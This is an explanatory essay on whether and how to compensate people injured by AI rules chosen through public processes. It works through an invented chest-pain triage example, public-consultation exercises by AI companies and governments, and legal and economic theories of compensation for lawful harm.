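# Compensating people harmed by publicly sanctioned AI value trade-offs

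## What does it mean to be harmed by a publicly chosen AI rule?

AI systems that advise large numbers of people must balance conflicting goods. A medical assistant that readily sends people to hospital will catch more emergencies but also send more people there unnecessarily. A choice like this, where reducing one harm means accepting more of another, is a value trade-off. Developers settle most of these trade-offs themselves, though some have begun to consult the public. When a public process has real authority over the choice, the result is a publicly sanctioned rule.

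Even a sensible rule that an AI system follows perfectly will leave some people worse off than a different rule would have. A no-fault fund could pay them if they showed an injury and its cause. They would not have to prove that anyone did wrong. Funds like this already pay people injured by vaccines, and New Zealand covers most accidental injuries in a similar way.

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have joined such a fund to a publicly chosen AI rule, and even a general no-fault fund for AI injuries has only been proposed. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposed a state-backed fund for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials in which firms test new technology under temporary legal exemptions. South Africa's draft national AI policy of 10 April 2026 included an "AI insurance superfund" for people hurt in cases where liability was unclear.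 The draft did not specify who would pay into the fund or who would count as affected, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The responsible minister withdrew the draft sixteen days after that date because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A new draft should reach cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will come only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

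Compensation for AI harms is rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how companies and others responded to recorded AI incidents, found compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%). Who received it typically depended on company discretion or legal negotiation.

### An invented example

The following example is invented and uses round numbers, but products of roughly this type exist. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and it advises the public on how urgently to seek care.

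A health assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations about chest pain. It estimates each user's risk of a heart attack and sends the user to hospital if the estimate passes a threshold. A public panel has to choose between two thresholds. We assume that a quarter of missed heart attacks lead to a lasting injury that prompt care would have prevented.

| | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
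| People sent to hospital | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Heart attacks missed | 80 | 200 |
| Lasting injuries among the missed cases | 20 | 50 |

The panel picks 0.2%. That saves 80,000 hospital visits and leaves 120 more heart attacks unrecognised.

Any threshold implies a rate of exchange between the two errors. A user whose estimate is exactly 0.2% has one chance in 500 of a heart attack, so a panel that sets the threshold there is willing to send about 500 people to hospital to find one heart attack, but not many more. At 0.1% the rate is 1,000 to one. The 80,000 people between the two thresholds include 120 with heart attacks, or one for every 667 visits. Someone who accepts the lower threshold would think that finding one heart attack justifies 667 visits, someone who prefers the higher one would disagree, and cardiology cannot settle which of them is right.

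### Rule harm, residual harm and defect harm

The panel's choice accounts for 30 of the 50 lasting injuries. The people who suffered these 30 injuries had estimates between 0.1% and 0.2%, so they stayed at home under the chosen threshold but would have been sent to hospital under the rejected one. Their injuries are rule harms, meaning injuries that happened because the system followed the chosen rule and that would have been avoided under the rejected alternative.

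The other 20 people had estimates below 0.1%. Prompt care would have helped them too, but they would not have received it under either threshold. An injury that would have happened under either rule considered is a residual harm.

Another ten people are injured because the assistant did not send them to hospital when the 0.2% rule required it. Perhaps their estimated risk was 0.6%, but a software error dropped the warning from the reply. These are defect harms, which happen because the system departed from the rule or because its developer built it carelessly. This brings the total to 60 injured people, half of whom were injured because of the rule.

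A system can apply the threshold correctly to an estimate that is wrong because its developer was careless. Suppose the assistant gave a woman an estimate of 0.15% only because its developer had never tested it on the symptoms that women tend to report, and a competent estimate would have been 0.5%. Her injury is a defect harm, even though the system followed the rule. The logged estimate is therefore enough to sort the cases in the invented example, where the estimates are sound, but it may not be enough in real cases.

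The count of rule harms also depends on which option the panel rejected. If the alternative to 0.2% had been sending everyone with chest pain to hospital, all 50 injuries among the missed cases would be rule harms, because that alternative would have avoided them all. A public process therefore has to record the rejected option if people are to be compensated for the choice.

The lower threshold would not have been harmless either. The example counts only missed heart attacks, but hospital visits can also injure people. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, a review of tools for emergency departments, reports that over-testing exposes patients to unnecessary invasive procedures, while patients whose acute coronary syndrome (the group of conditions that includes heart attacks) goes unnoticed die at nearly twice the rate of those admitted with it.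 If the panel had picked 0.1%, someone among the extra 80,000 visitors might have suffered a complication from an unnecessary procedure, which would also have been a rule harm.

### What the public chooses and what the developer controls

Each possible threshold produces some number of needless hospital visits and some number of missed heart attacks. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a curve. Moving the threshold moves the assistant along this curve, so reducing one type of error increases the other.

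Real triage data show this pattern. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 1,433 people who had contacted a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain. Within six weeks, 235 of them had a major event, meaning death or a condition that needed urgent hospital care. According to the study, referring everyone who scored at least one point on INTERCHEST, a simple points score, would have missed 14 major events and produced 747 unnecessary referrals. Raising the cut-off to two points for the same patients would have increased the misses to 43 and reduced the unnecessary referrals to 460.

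A better tool can reduce both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. For acute coronary syndrome alone, the protocol that the Dutch service used missed 14 cases and generated 802 unnecessary referrals, while INTERCHEST with the two-point cut-off would have missed 11 and generated 565. For major events as a whole, the same cut-off would have avoided 231 unnecessary referrals but missed three more cases. These figures are reconstructions from old records, and nobody has yet shown that callers would do better if staff used the score live.

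AI can do the same for harder readings. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, describes a US registry of 1,032 patients for whom hospitals had already called out an emergency team to open a blocked artery. An AI reading of their electrocardiograms would have raised the share of true cases recognised from 71% to 92% and cut false alarms from 41.8% to 7.9%. In a smaller study at one academic hospital, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, the model recognised 89.2% of true cases, compared with 68.3% for the standard criteria, and correctly identified 86 of 118 false alarms. In both studies, too, the software read the electrocardiograms retrospectively.

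The public chooses a point on a curve whose position depends on the developer's skill. The distinction matters because people tend to ask for points that are not on the curve. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors about patients without typical symptoms. About 70% would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of between 0.1% and 1%, and three quarters wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each true case. The researchers concluded that doctors could not achieve both using clinical judgement alone. Getting below 1% would mean referring virtually everyone, and holding unnecessary referrals to 25 to 50 per case would raise the miss rate to somewhere between 1% and 5%. They also thought that science could not determine which ratio was acceptable, and that the discussion needed a much broader audience,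 including people outside medicine. Their argument directly supports public choice, although they were not writing about AI.

Some systems may fall far short of the best available curve. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health written cases with a known correct answer. Its recommendations were not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to cases that people could safely have monitored at home. Changing the threshold cannot fix a system that errs this often in both directions.

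The severity of the problem is open to dispute. The four emergency cases came from only two clinical scenarios, and one of those scenarios, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The system had no failures in four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. The test also required it to answer with one of four letters, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the way researchers pose the question. OpenAI has had most of a year since then to change the product. Wider evidence on AI triage shows a milder problem. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found tools that underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and overrated it in 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event attributable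 to AI triage.

The number of missed heart attacks is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible. Two hundred misses might result from a trade-off the panel knowingly accepted, or from a poor model whose options no panel should have had to choose between.

### The vocabulary of paying for harm

Courts usually ask about fault first. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard account of the negligence rule, under which a person who causes harm pays only if he was at fault, meaning that he took less care than the courts require. In the example, this rule fits the ten defect harms best, but it covers them only if the developer could reasonably have prevented the error.

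Strict liability requires a particular party to pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. A model state bill on catastrophic AI harm from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would apply this rule to AI developers, making them liable "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". Strict liability could make the developer of the chest-pain assistant pay for the 30 rule harms as well, even though it set the threshold exactly where the panel told it to.

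No-fault compensation also does not depend on carelessness, but it does not require finding a culprit to pay for the harm. Payment depends on injury and cause, and the money usually comes from a pool. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers such funds for harm done by AI agents and sees speed as their main advantage, since nobody has to work out which firm in a long supply chain made which mistake. A fund would still have to establish cause, which is hard in the example because it means telling the 30 from the 20.

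Many no-fault schemes include an exclusive remedy, a rule that the fund replaces the right to sue. Under workers' compensation in the United States, a familiar example, employees get defined benefits promptly but for the most part cannot sue their employer, even a negligent one, as Los Angeles County's *About Workers' Compensation* explains. If a fund for the chest-pain assistant covered all 60 injured people on those terms, the ten with defect harms would lose the right to sue along with the other 50.

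This raises the worry about moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else pays for the harm. Haykel predicts that AI developers who can count on a collective fund may put too little into safety research and testing, but this is not an empirical finding.

Experience rating and recourse are meant to limit the damage. Experience rating sets each payer's levy by its own record of injuries. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation applies it to employers, who can earn a discount of up to 50% on their work levy or face a surcharge of up to 100%, according to ACC's *Experience Rating*. Recourse is the fund's right to recover what it paid from a party at fault. Haykel points to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in the United States, which pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not, and then pursues that party for the money. A fund for the chest-pain assistant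 could likewise pay the people injured in the ten defect harms first, then seek to recover the money from the developer.

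## How are AI behaviour rules chosen with public input, and does that amount to public approval?

The panel in the chest-pain example knew how many people each threshold would injure, and the developer had to use the threshold the panel picked. Real exercises have given the public less information or less control. AI companies have surveyed people about how chatbots should behave but kept the final decision. Governments have written binding rules for self-driving cars without estimating how many injuries to expect.

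The difference matters for compensation. A developer normally answers for the design of its product, so if someone else is to bear part of the cost, the choice that caused the injuries should really have been the public's. No statute defines when that is the case, but five conditions seem reasonable:

- The people at risk had a voice. In the example, these are people with chest pain, as well as the hospitals and taxpayers who gain from fewer visits.
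- Those who made the choice knew roughly how many injuries to expect under each option.
- They faced the trade-off itself. Someone who agrees that an assistant should be careful, and also that it should not alarm people, has not yet picked a threshold.
- The developer had to follow the decision. If it was free to reject the result, the choice was still its own.
- The public can revise the decision if injuries turn out worse than expected, or if a better system changes the options.

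### Surveys by AI companies

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company compared it with public opinion, as described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their ranking.

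To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the same prompts and answers to a reasoning model and told it to rank the answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, but they did not comment on the Spec itself. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

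The 80% figure is weaker evidence of approval than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledged that training the ranking model on human preference data probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. An average can also hide poor results for a small group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a response most people accept may still consistently fail a minority. In the chest-pain example, the rule injures 30 people in a million conversations, which would barely change any average of user opinion.

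OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one method, a reasoning model suggested edits to the Spec and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the edits. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not detect, such as mass manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

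OpenAI still treats public feedback as one of several inputs to its Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public input has less influence on the rules with the highest authority, which include those meant to prevent direct physical harm.

OpenAI also acknowledged that participants "judged behavior differences in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". They could say whether a model should write erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety. A similar survey on chest pain might show people four replies to one worried user. Many would probably prefer the reply advising him to go to hospital, but they would not learn that treating everyone this cautiously means 80,000 more hospital visits.

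Anthropic had tried a different method in 2023, together with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers used the votes to sort people into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off only because it gave the public list 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

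The researchers reworded the winning statements as a set of instructions, called a constitution, and trained a model on it. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's existing constitution. The public version showed less bias in all nine social categories tested and did about as well on language and mathematics, so public input can apparently change a model without making it less capable. It is less certain that the model followed the public's rules, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this.

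The scoring method can find common ground, but it is poorly suited to settling trade-offs. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of the other want the lower chest-pain threshold, and everyone else wants the higher one. The lower threshold scores 0.27 and the higher one 0.07, so the constitution would include neither. The method tends to favour principles that most people can accept. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model was to prefer the response least likely to let a human being come to harm, but the principle did not specify how many needless hospital visits would be acceptable to prevent that harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that choosing them would take "much more human input and care". The exercise also did not oblige Anthropic to use the public's rules in its products.

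### Proposals for stronger public control

Two groups of researchers proposed in 2026 to give the public more power. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that countries building their own AI models write the models' constitutions with their citizens, and use Denmark as an example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. It could mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement survived informed discussion, came from an identifiable group and concerned values rather than facts. The constitution would then include a main version of the provision and one or more minority versions, with a record of who supported each and why.

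If the main version set the chest-pain threshold at 0.2% and the minority version set it at 0.1%, a compensation fund would have the record it needs of the rejected option. But Beltoft and colleagues do not want the constitution to fix what the model does about a contested provision. The model might present both positions, use the main version by default, or refer the question to a human. Only using the main version by default would work here, because an assistant that has to tell someone whether to go to hospital tonight needs a single threshold.

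So far Beltoft and colleagues have tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. This is some evidence that the process could resist sabotage, though that share of seats is a demanding assumption. The simulation doesn't show whether real citizens could agree on a trade-off or understand its consequences.

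Beltoft and colleagues also use Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale of citizen power on which consulting people without any duty to act on their answers counts as tokenism. They do not regard such consultation as illegitimate in itself, but they think its organisers should be clear that it does not grant authority. The OpenAI and Anthropic exercises are both consultations of this kind.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues for public control over much more than the written rules. It draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Stakeholders, including the general public, would have a say in whether to use AI for a task, which data to collect, how to label the data and what the system should optimise. Training objectives can also contain trade-offs, for example between accuracy,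 safety and cost, and a panel that sees only the finished system has no say in them.

This is a fair point, but wider public control would complicate compensation. If a public body had chosen the test data for the chest-pain assistant, the developer could argue that poor estimates for women were part of the publicly sanctioned rule and not a defect. Bachmann and colleagues propose no specific mechanism and present no study of how one would work in practice.

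### Rules for self-driving cars

Governments have gone further with self-driving cars. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry, and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published twenty rules for automated driving. Under one of them, a car that cannot avoid a crash must not choose between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, although manufacturers may program it to reduce the number of people hurt. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this a technical requirement. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics.

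This is a value trade-off. Some people would want a car to spare a child rather than an elderly man, and the law rules that out for the sake of equal treatment. The law binds manufacturers, and parliament can amend it. But the public played a small part, since the commission was made up of appointed experts and citizens had a say mainly through their elected representatives.

Britain is still working on its rules for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any self-driving vehicle under the Act. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either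 House objects. The Act also sets the aim that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and should make the roads safer overall.

The government began with a call for evidence in summer 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports 80 responses, only 15 of them from individuals. Insurers sent nine, vehicle developers and manufacturers seven, and safety and road-user groups eleven. No disability group replied. Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low, partly because it suggested that the government accepted the current number of road deaths.

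The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, reported in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Participants wanted the government rather than the industry to set the standard, and they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. They broadly accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than an average driver. But they knew little about real collision rates, and when they looked at examples of crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. They may therefore have accepted the standard expecting fewer injuries than it would allow.

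In June 2026 the government published a draft statement for public comment in a Department for Transport consultation paper also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). The statement's ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The main choice was whether self-driving cars should have to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, or safer. The department preferred the first option, arguing that a stricter standard would delay the cars and the expected reduction in crashes. It explained this reasoning and asked the public whether they agreed, so the consultation came closer to presenting a real trade-off than either company survey did.

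It did not tell people how many injuries to expect. The department wrote that zero collisions would be unrealistic, but it rejected a numerical safety target. It argued that Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically meaningful results and that police collision data are unreliable in some areas. It cited research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complex roads. These are good reasons not to promise a figure, but the department could still have published a rough range and explained how uncertain it was.

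The UK government's consultation on draft safety principles for automated vehicles closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft is not yet an approved rule. The government plans to put a final version to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

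Londoners could be sharing the road with driverless taxis before Parliament has voted on the safety standard. Companies have been testing cars in London and hoped to launch passenger services before the end of 2026, under a separate permit scheme. The London Assembly Transport Committee explains that the national government grants these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October, Transport for London had not yet published guidance on how it would decide.

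### Which decisions could justify moving the cost?

| | People at risk had a voice | Expected injuries known | Faced the trade-off | Binds the developer | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Partly: US adults familiar with generative AI | No | No | No | By the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Partly: English readers in 19 countries | No | No | No | By the company |
| German law, 2021 | Mainly through parliament | No | Yes | Yes | By parliament |
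| UK draft statement, 2026 | Partly: consultation and workshops, then Parliament | Only that some collisions will happen | Partly | Once Parliament approves it | By ministers, unless Parliament objects |

The company surveys cannot justify shifting any of the cost of compensation away from the company. Participants gave useful opinions, but the company made the decision and should be held responsible for it.

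The UK statement will have much more authority if Parliament approves it. The missing injury estimate is a weakness, though perhaps not a decisive one, since legislatures also set speed limits without announcing how many deaths they expect. But a driver who keeps to the speed limit may still have to compensate people he injures, so approval that frees a developer from paying compensation has to meet a higher standard.

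A bigger problem is that the UK statement sets only a minimum. A manufacturer still decides how hard its car brakes, how long it waits at a junction and how much room it gives a cyclist, as long as the result is safe enough. If a car that meets the standard hurts a cyclist, the cause will usually be one of those decisions, which Parliament did not make. The rejected alternative, a standard higher than "careful and competent", is also too vague to use. The Department for Transport noted that nobody has defined such a standard, so nobody could work out which injuries it would have prevented. Hardly any injury could therefore qualify as a rule harm. Britain has separate rules on who pays after a crash, and the draft gives no reason to relax them for manufacturers.

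The German rule has the best claim to public approval, because it is precise and the alternative is obvious. The lack of an injury estimate also matters less, since the ban mostly affects who is hurt rather than how many. But the rule could only cover the probably very rare crashes in which a car had to endanger one person or another and would have chosen differently without the ban.

Public approval of something like the chest-pain assistant would require a public body with legal authority to choose between specific thresholds, with an estimate of the injuries under each. None of the exercises described here has included such a choice.

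## Why pay anyone if the rule was fairly chosen and correctly followed?

Suppose a public body picks the 0.2% threshold in a way that meets all five conditions for public approval, and the developer builds a sound assistant that applies it. The 30 rule harms still happen. Nobody has done anything wrong, so the most common reason for making someone pay doesn't apply.

Economists, philosophers and lawyers have found other reasons to pay, mostly while arguing about grain tariffs, docks and vaccines. Applying those reasons to an AI system is an inference from those cases.

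### Winners who could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for reforms that help some people and hurt others. A reform passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. The payment is only a theoretical possibility, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should be paid was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

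Invented prices show how the test works for chest pain. Suppose avoiding a hospital visit is worth $500 and $500,000 would make up for a lasting injury. The higher threshold saves 80,000 visits, worth $40 million, and causes 30 injuries, which cost $15 million. The winners could pay the injured in full and keep $25 million, so the higher threshold passes. It passes even if they pay nothing, in which case the 30 injured people lose $15 million between them while everyone else gains.

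Hicks (1939) observed in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that governments had usually carried out such reforms without paying the losers, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think compensation was always due, because it was a question of distribution on which people's interests conflict. But he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to count any output lost through the plan. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, holding that compensation should count in economic policy only if someone actually pays it (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999).

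The test also has a technical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass. Value trade-offs have this form, so a pass is not conclusive even on the test's own terms. In any case, a pass shows only that a panel can afford to compensate people and gives it no reason to do so.

### When refusing costs more than paying

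The American legal scholar Frank Michelman offered a reason in 1967, when he asked when governments should compensate people who lose out from public projects. He compared three quantities. Efficiency gains are a project's benefits minus the losses it inflicts. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to settle the claims, including similar claims that officials cannot easily tell apart. They exclude the compensation itself, which only moves money between people. Demoralization costs are the distress of losers and their sympathisers at learning that no payment will come, plus the production lost when they, or onlookers who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

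In words, his rule has two parts:

- Pay compensation if demoralization costs are greater than settlement costs.
- Go ahead with the project only if its efficiency gains are greater than the smaller of those two costs.

Suppose that settling the chest-pain claims would cost $2 million. If the public body refuses to pay, some users may stop trusting the assistant and go to hospital against its advice. Each extra visit by someone between the two thresholds costs $500 and prevents, on average, $187.50 worth of injury, a net loss of $312.50. Refusing therefore costs more than paying if more than 6,400 people, or 8% of the 80,000, react this way. Counting their distress would lower that number. The decision depends on how many people would react this way, which nobody knows.

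Michelman thought that people cope better with random misfortune than with losses imposed by a majority, because a majority can act strategically and may target them again. He recognised that this was an assumption about psychology. In his view, the case for payment is stronger when the loss is severe, when the victim is easy to identify and when the project's overall benefit is doubtful, and weaker when many people bear similar burdens. Most of these factors favour paying for the 30 rule harms, which are severe, rare and identifiable from the logs. The overall benefit of the higher threshold is also open to dispute.

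He also proposed a fairness test, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal to pay is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that consistently refusing to pay in such cases would leave people like him at less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. This could be true if compensation were so expensive that it prevented useful projects. It isn't true on the invented figures, because settling the claims would take only $2 million of a $25 million net gain.

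### Justified acts that still create a debt

The best-known legal case arose from a storm on Lake Superior. On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind rose to 50 miles per hour. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

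In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), Minnesota's Supreme Court found that a ship's crew had shown good judgement and "prudent seamanship" in keeping the ship tied to a dock during a storm. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had deliberately held the ship there to save it. The court added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. A dissenting judge thought the actual damage was also an accident, since the crew had taken proper care.

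Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gave the moral version. A blizzard strands you in the mountains, so you break into a locked cabin, eat the owner's food and burn his furniture to stay alive. You were right to do so, but almost everyone would agree that you owe him compensation. Feinberg explained this with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You infringe someone's right when you act against it, and you violate it only if you also act wrongly. You owe the owner compensation because you infringed his property right, even though you didn't violate it.

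Feinberg rejected the idea that property rights contain an unwritten exception for emergencies, which would mean that you infringed nothing. He said it does not fit how most people understand property. If the owner had no right in the matter, he might deserve sympathy or charity, but he could hardly be owed compensation.

Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, thinks that philosophers have drawn far too much from the dock case. The case concerned property sacrificed to save other property, and nothing suggested that the crew were in danger. Christie denies that people must pay for property they destroy to save a human life, so he would reject Feinberg's conclusion about the cabin. But he thinks it obvious that people may not consciously sacrifice someone else's property to save their own. The chest-pain panel is open to a similar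 complaint, because it knowingly accepted injuries to reduce hospital visits.

The more serious difficulty is that the cabin owner clearly owned the window, but it is much less clear that a user with a 0.15% risk of a heart attack had a right to be sent to hospital. The assistant did not cause his heart attack, and if no level of risk gives a user that right, the panel infringed no right by setting the threshold at 0.2%. A vaccine injury or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car that was following a public rule would fit the cabin case better, because the vaccine or the car itself does the damage.

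### Lawful sacrifice in German and French law

Some legal systems make the state pay for harm it causes lawfully. German lawyers call such a claim *Aufopferung*, or sacrifice. It goes back to the Prussian legal code of 1794, which required the state to compensate anyone it forced to give up particular rights or advantages for the common good. German courts long limited the claim to property. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice extended it to life and health, in a case about compulsory smallpox vaccination. The law could require everyone to put up with a sore arm and a mild fever, but a person with a severe injury had given up much more than that. The court treated this as a special sacrifice, for which the state owed compensation even though the vaccination was lawful.

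French courts reach similar results through the principle of equality before public burdens, rooted in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. In 1923 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, heard the case of Basilio Couitéas, a landowner in Tunisia who had won the right to remove people occupying his land. The government had refused to send troops because it feared serious unrest. The court accepted the refusal as lawful but held that Couitéas should not have to bear the burden of public order alone. In 1938 it applied the principle to an act of parliament. A law protecting dairy farmers had banned cream substitutes, including one made by a company called La Fleurette. The state had to pay the company because nothing indicated that parliament had wanted La Fleurette to carry this burden.

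Under the French principle, the loss must be special (it falls on only a few people) and abnormal (it is more serious than the ordinary inconveniences of living under government). Thirty lasting injuries in a million conversations would probably meet both conditions.

Compulsion is harder to show. The state required people to accept the smallpox vaccine, but nobody has to ask a health assistant about chest pain, and a user it tells to stay at home can still go to hospital. Compensation need not depend on strict compulsion, though, since German statutes now cover injuries from vaccines that the authorities only recommend. The comparison with vaccination would be much closer if a public health service sent all callers to the assistant first, or refused to admit patients without its referral.

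### Risks that run in one direction

George Fletcher, another American legal scholar, argued in 1972 that people should be able to recover compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks that are greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people he flies over, who pose no such risk to him. If he crashes into a house, he should pay even if he was careful. Two pilots in the same airspace expose each other to similar risks, so if they collide, a pilot should pay only if he was at fault.

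Chest-pain patients pose no comparable danger to the developer, which favours making the developer pay. However, Fletcher also allowed excuses, including compulsion, and a developer legally required to use 0.2% could argue that it had no choice. The public body that imposed the threshold would then be a more natural payer.

*Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) applies the theory to vaccines and extends it from nonreciprocal risks to nonreciprocal harms. Everyone who takes a vaccine may face much the same risk, yet a few people suffer all the injuries. The extension also suits the chest-pain rule, which distributes risk and harm in the same way among users with similar estimates.

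Who receives the savings also matters. The 80,000 people between the thresholds avoid a visit and bear the whole risk of a rule harm. If they pay for their own care, each saves $500 and accepts an average injury cost of $187.50, for an average net gain of $312.50. But suppose taxpayers fund the hospital and receive $400 of the saving, leaving each person with $100 worth of time and travel. Each person then loses $87.50 on average, and taxpayers gain at their expense. A panel in a country with public hospitals therefore has a stronger reason to compensate them.

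### Four objections

If everyone can expect to gain from the rule, that is a good reason to adopt it but a poor reason to leave the people it injures unpaid. Before users know their own estimates, each has an 8% chance of avoiding a visit, worth $40 on average, and a 3 in 100,000 chance of a rule harm, which costs $15 on average. If they share the savings equally, as patients or as taxpayers, each can expect to gain $25. Suppose each user also contributed $17 to a compensation scheme, with $15 funding the payments and $2 covering settlement costs. Each could still expect to gain $23, and nobody would face a $500,000 loss. Most people would probably prefer that protection to the extra $2.

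Hicks considered a tougher version, in which losers should have allowed for the risk and so deserve nothing. He thought this argument was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions, but warned that applying it everywhere would weaken the case for reform. It applies to someone who loses business to a new AI product, but less well to the chest-pain threshold, which is a public decision about how to use a product.

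A user's consent would count against compensation if he had understood both thresholds and chosen the higher one himself. A frightened man who opens the assistant at two in the morning has not done that, even if its terms warn that it can miss heart attacks. And someone who does agree to a risk has not necessarily agreed to go without compensation. Employees who accept dangerous jobs, for example, still receive workers' compensation when they are hurt. People who never used the system, such as the cyclist hit by a self-driving car, have not consented at all.

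It is harder to explain why the 30 should receive money when other unlucky people do not. Someone who has the same heart attack without consulting the assistant may be just as badly disabled and have the same bills. Michelman's answer, that people resent deliberate public decisions more than bad luck, works best when a majority singles out a group. The panel did not know who would be injured, and to the victims the result may look much like ordinary bad luck. A better answer is that the public saved money by exposing these people to a risk and can return part of the saving to them. This explains why it owes them something that it does not owe everyone who is ill, but it does not justify neglecting the others. Owen Woodhouse, the judge whose 1967 report led to New Zealand's accident scheme, argued that the whole community should take responsibility for injured people, however they were injured.

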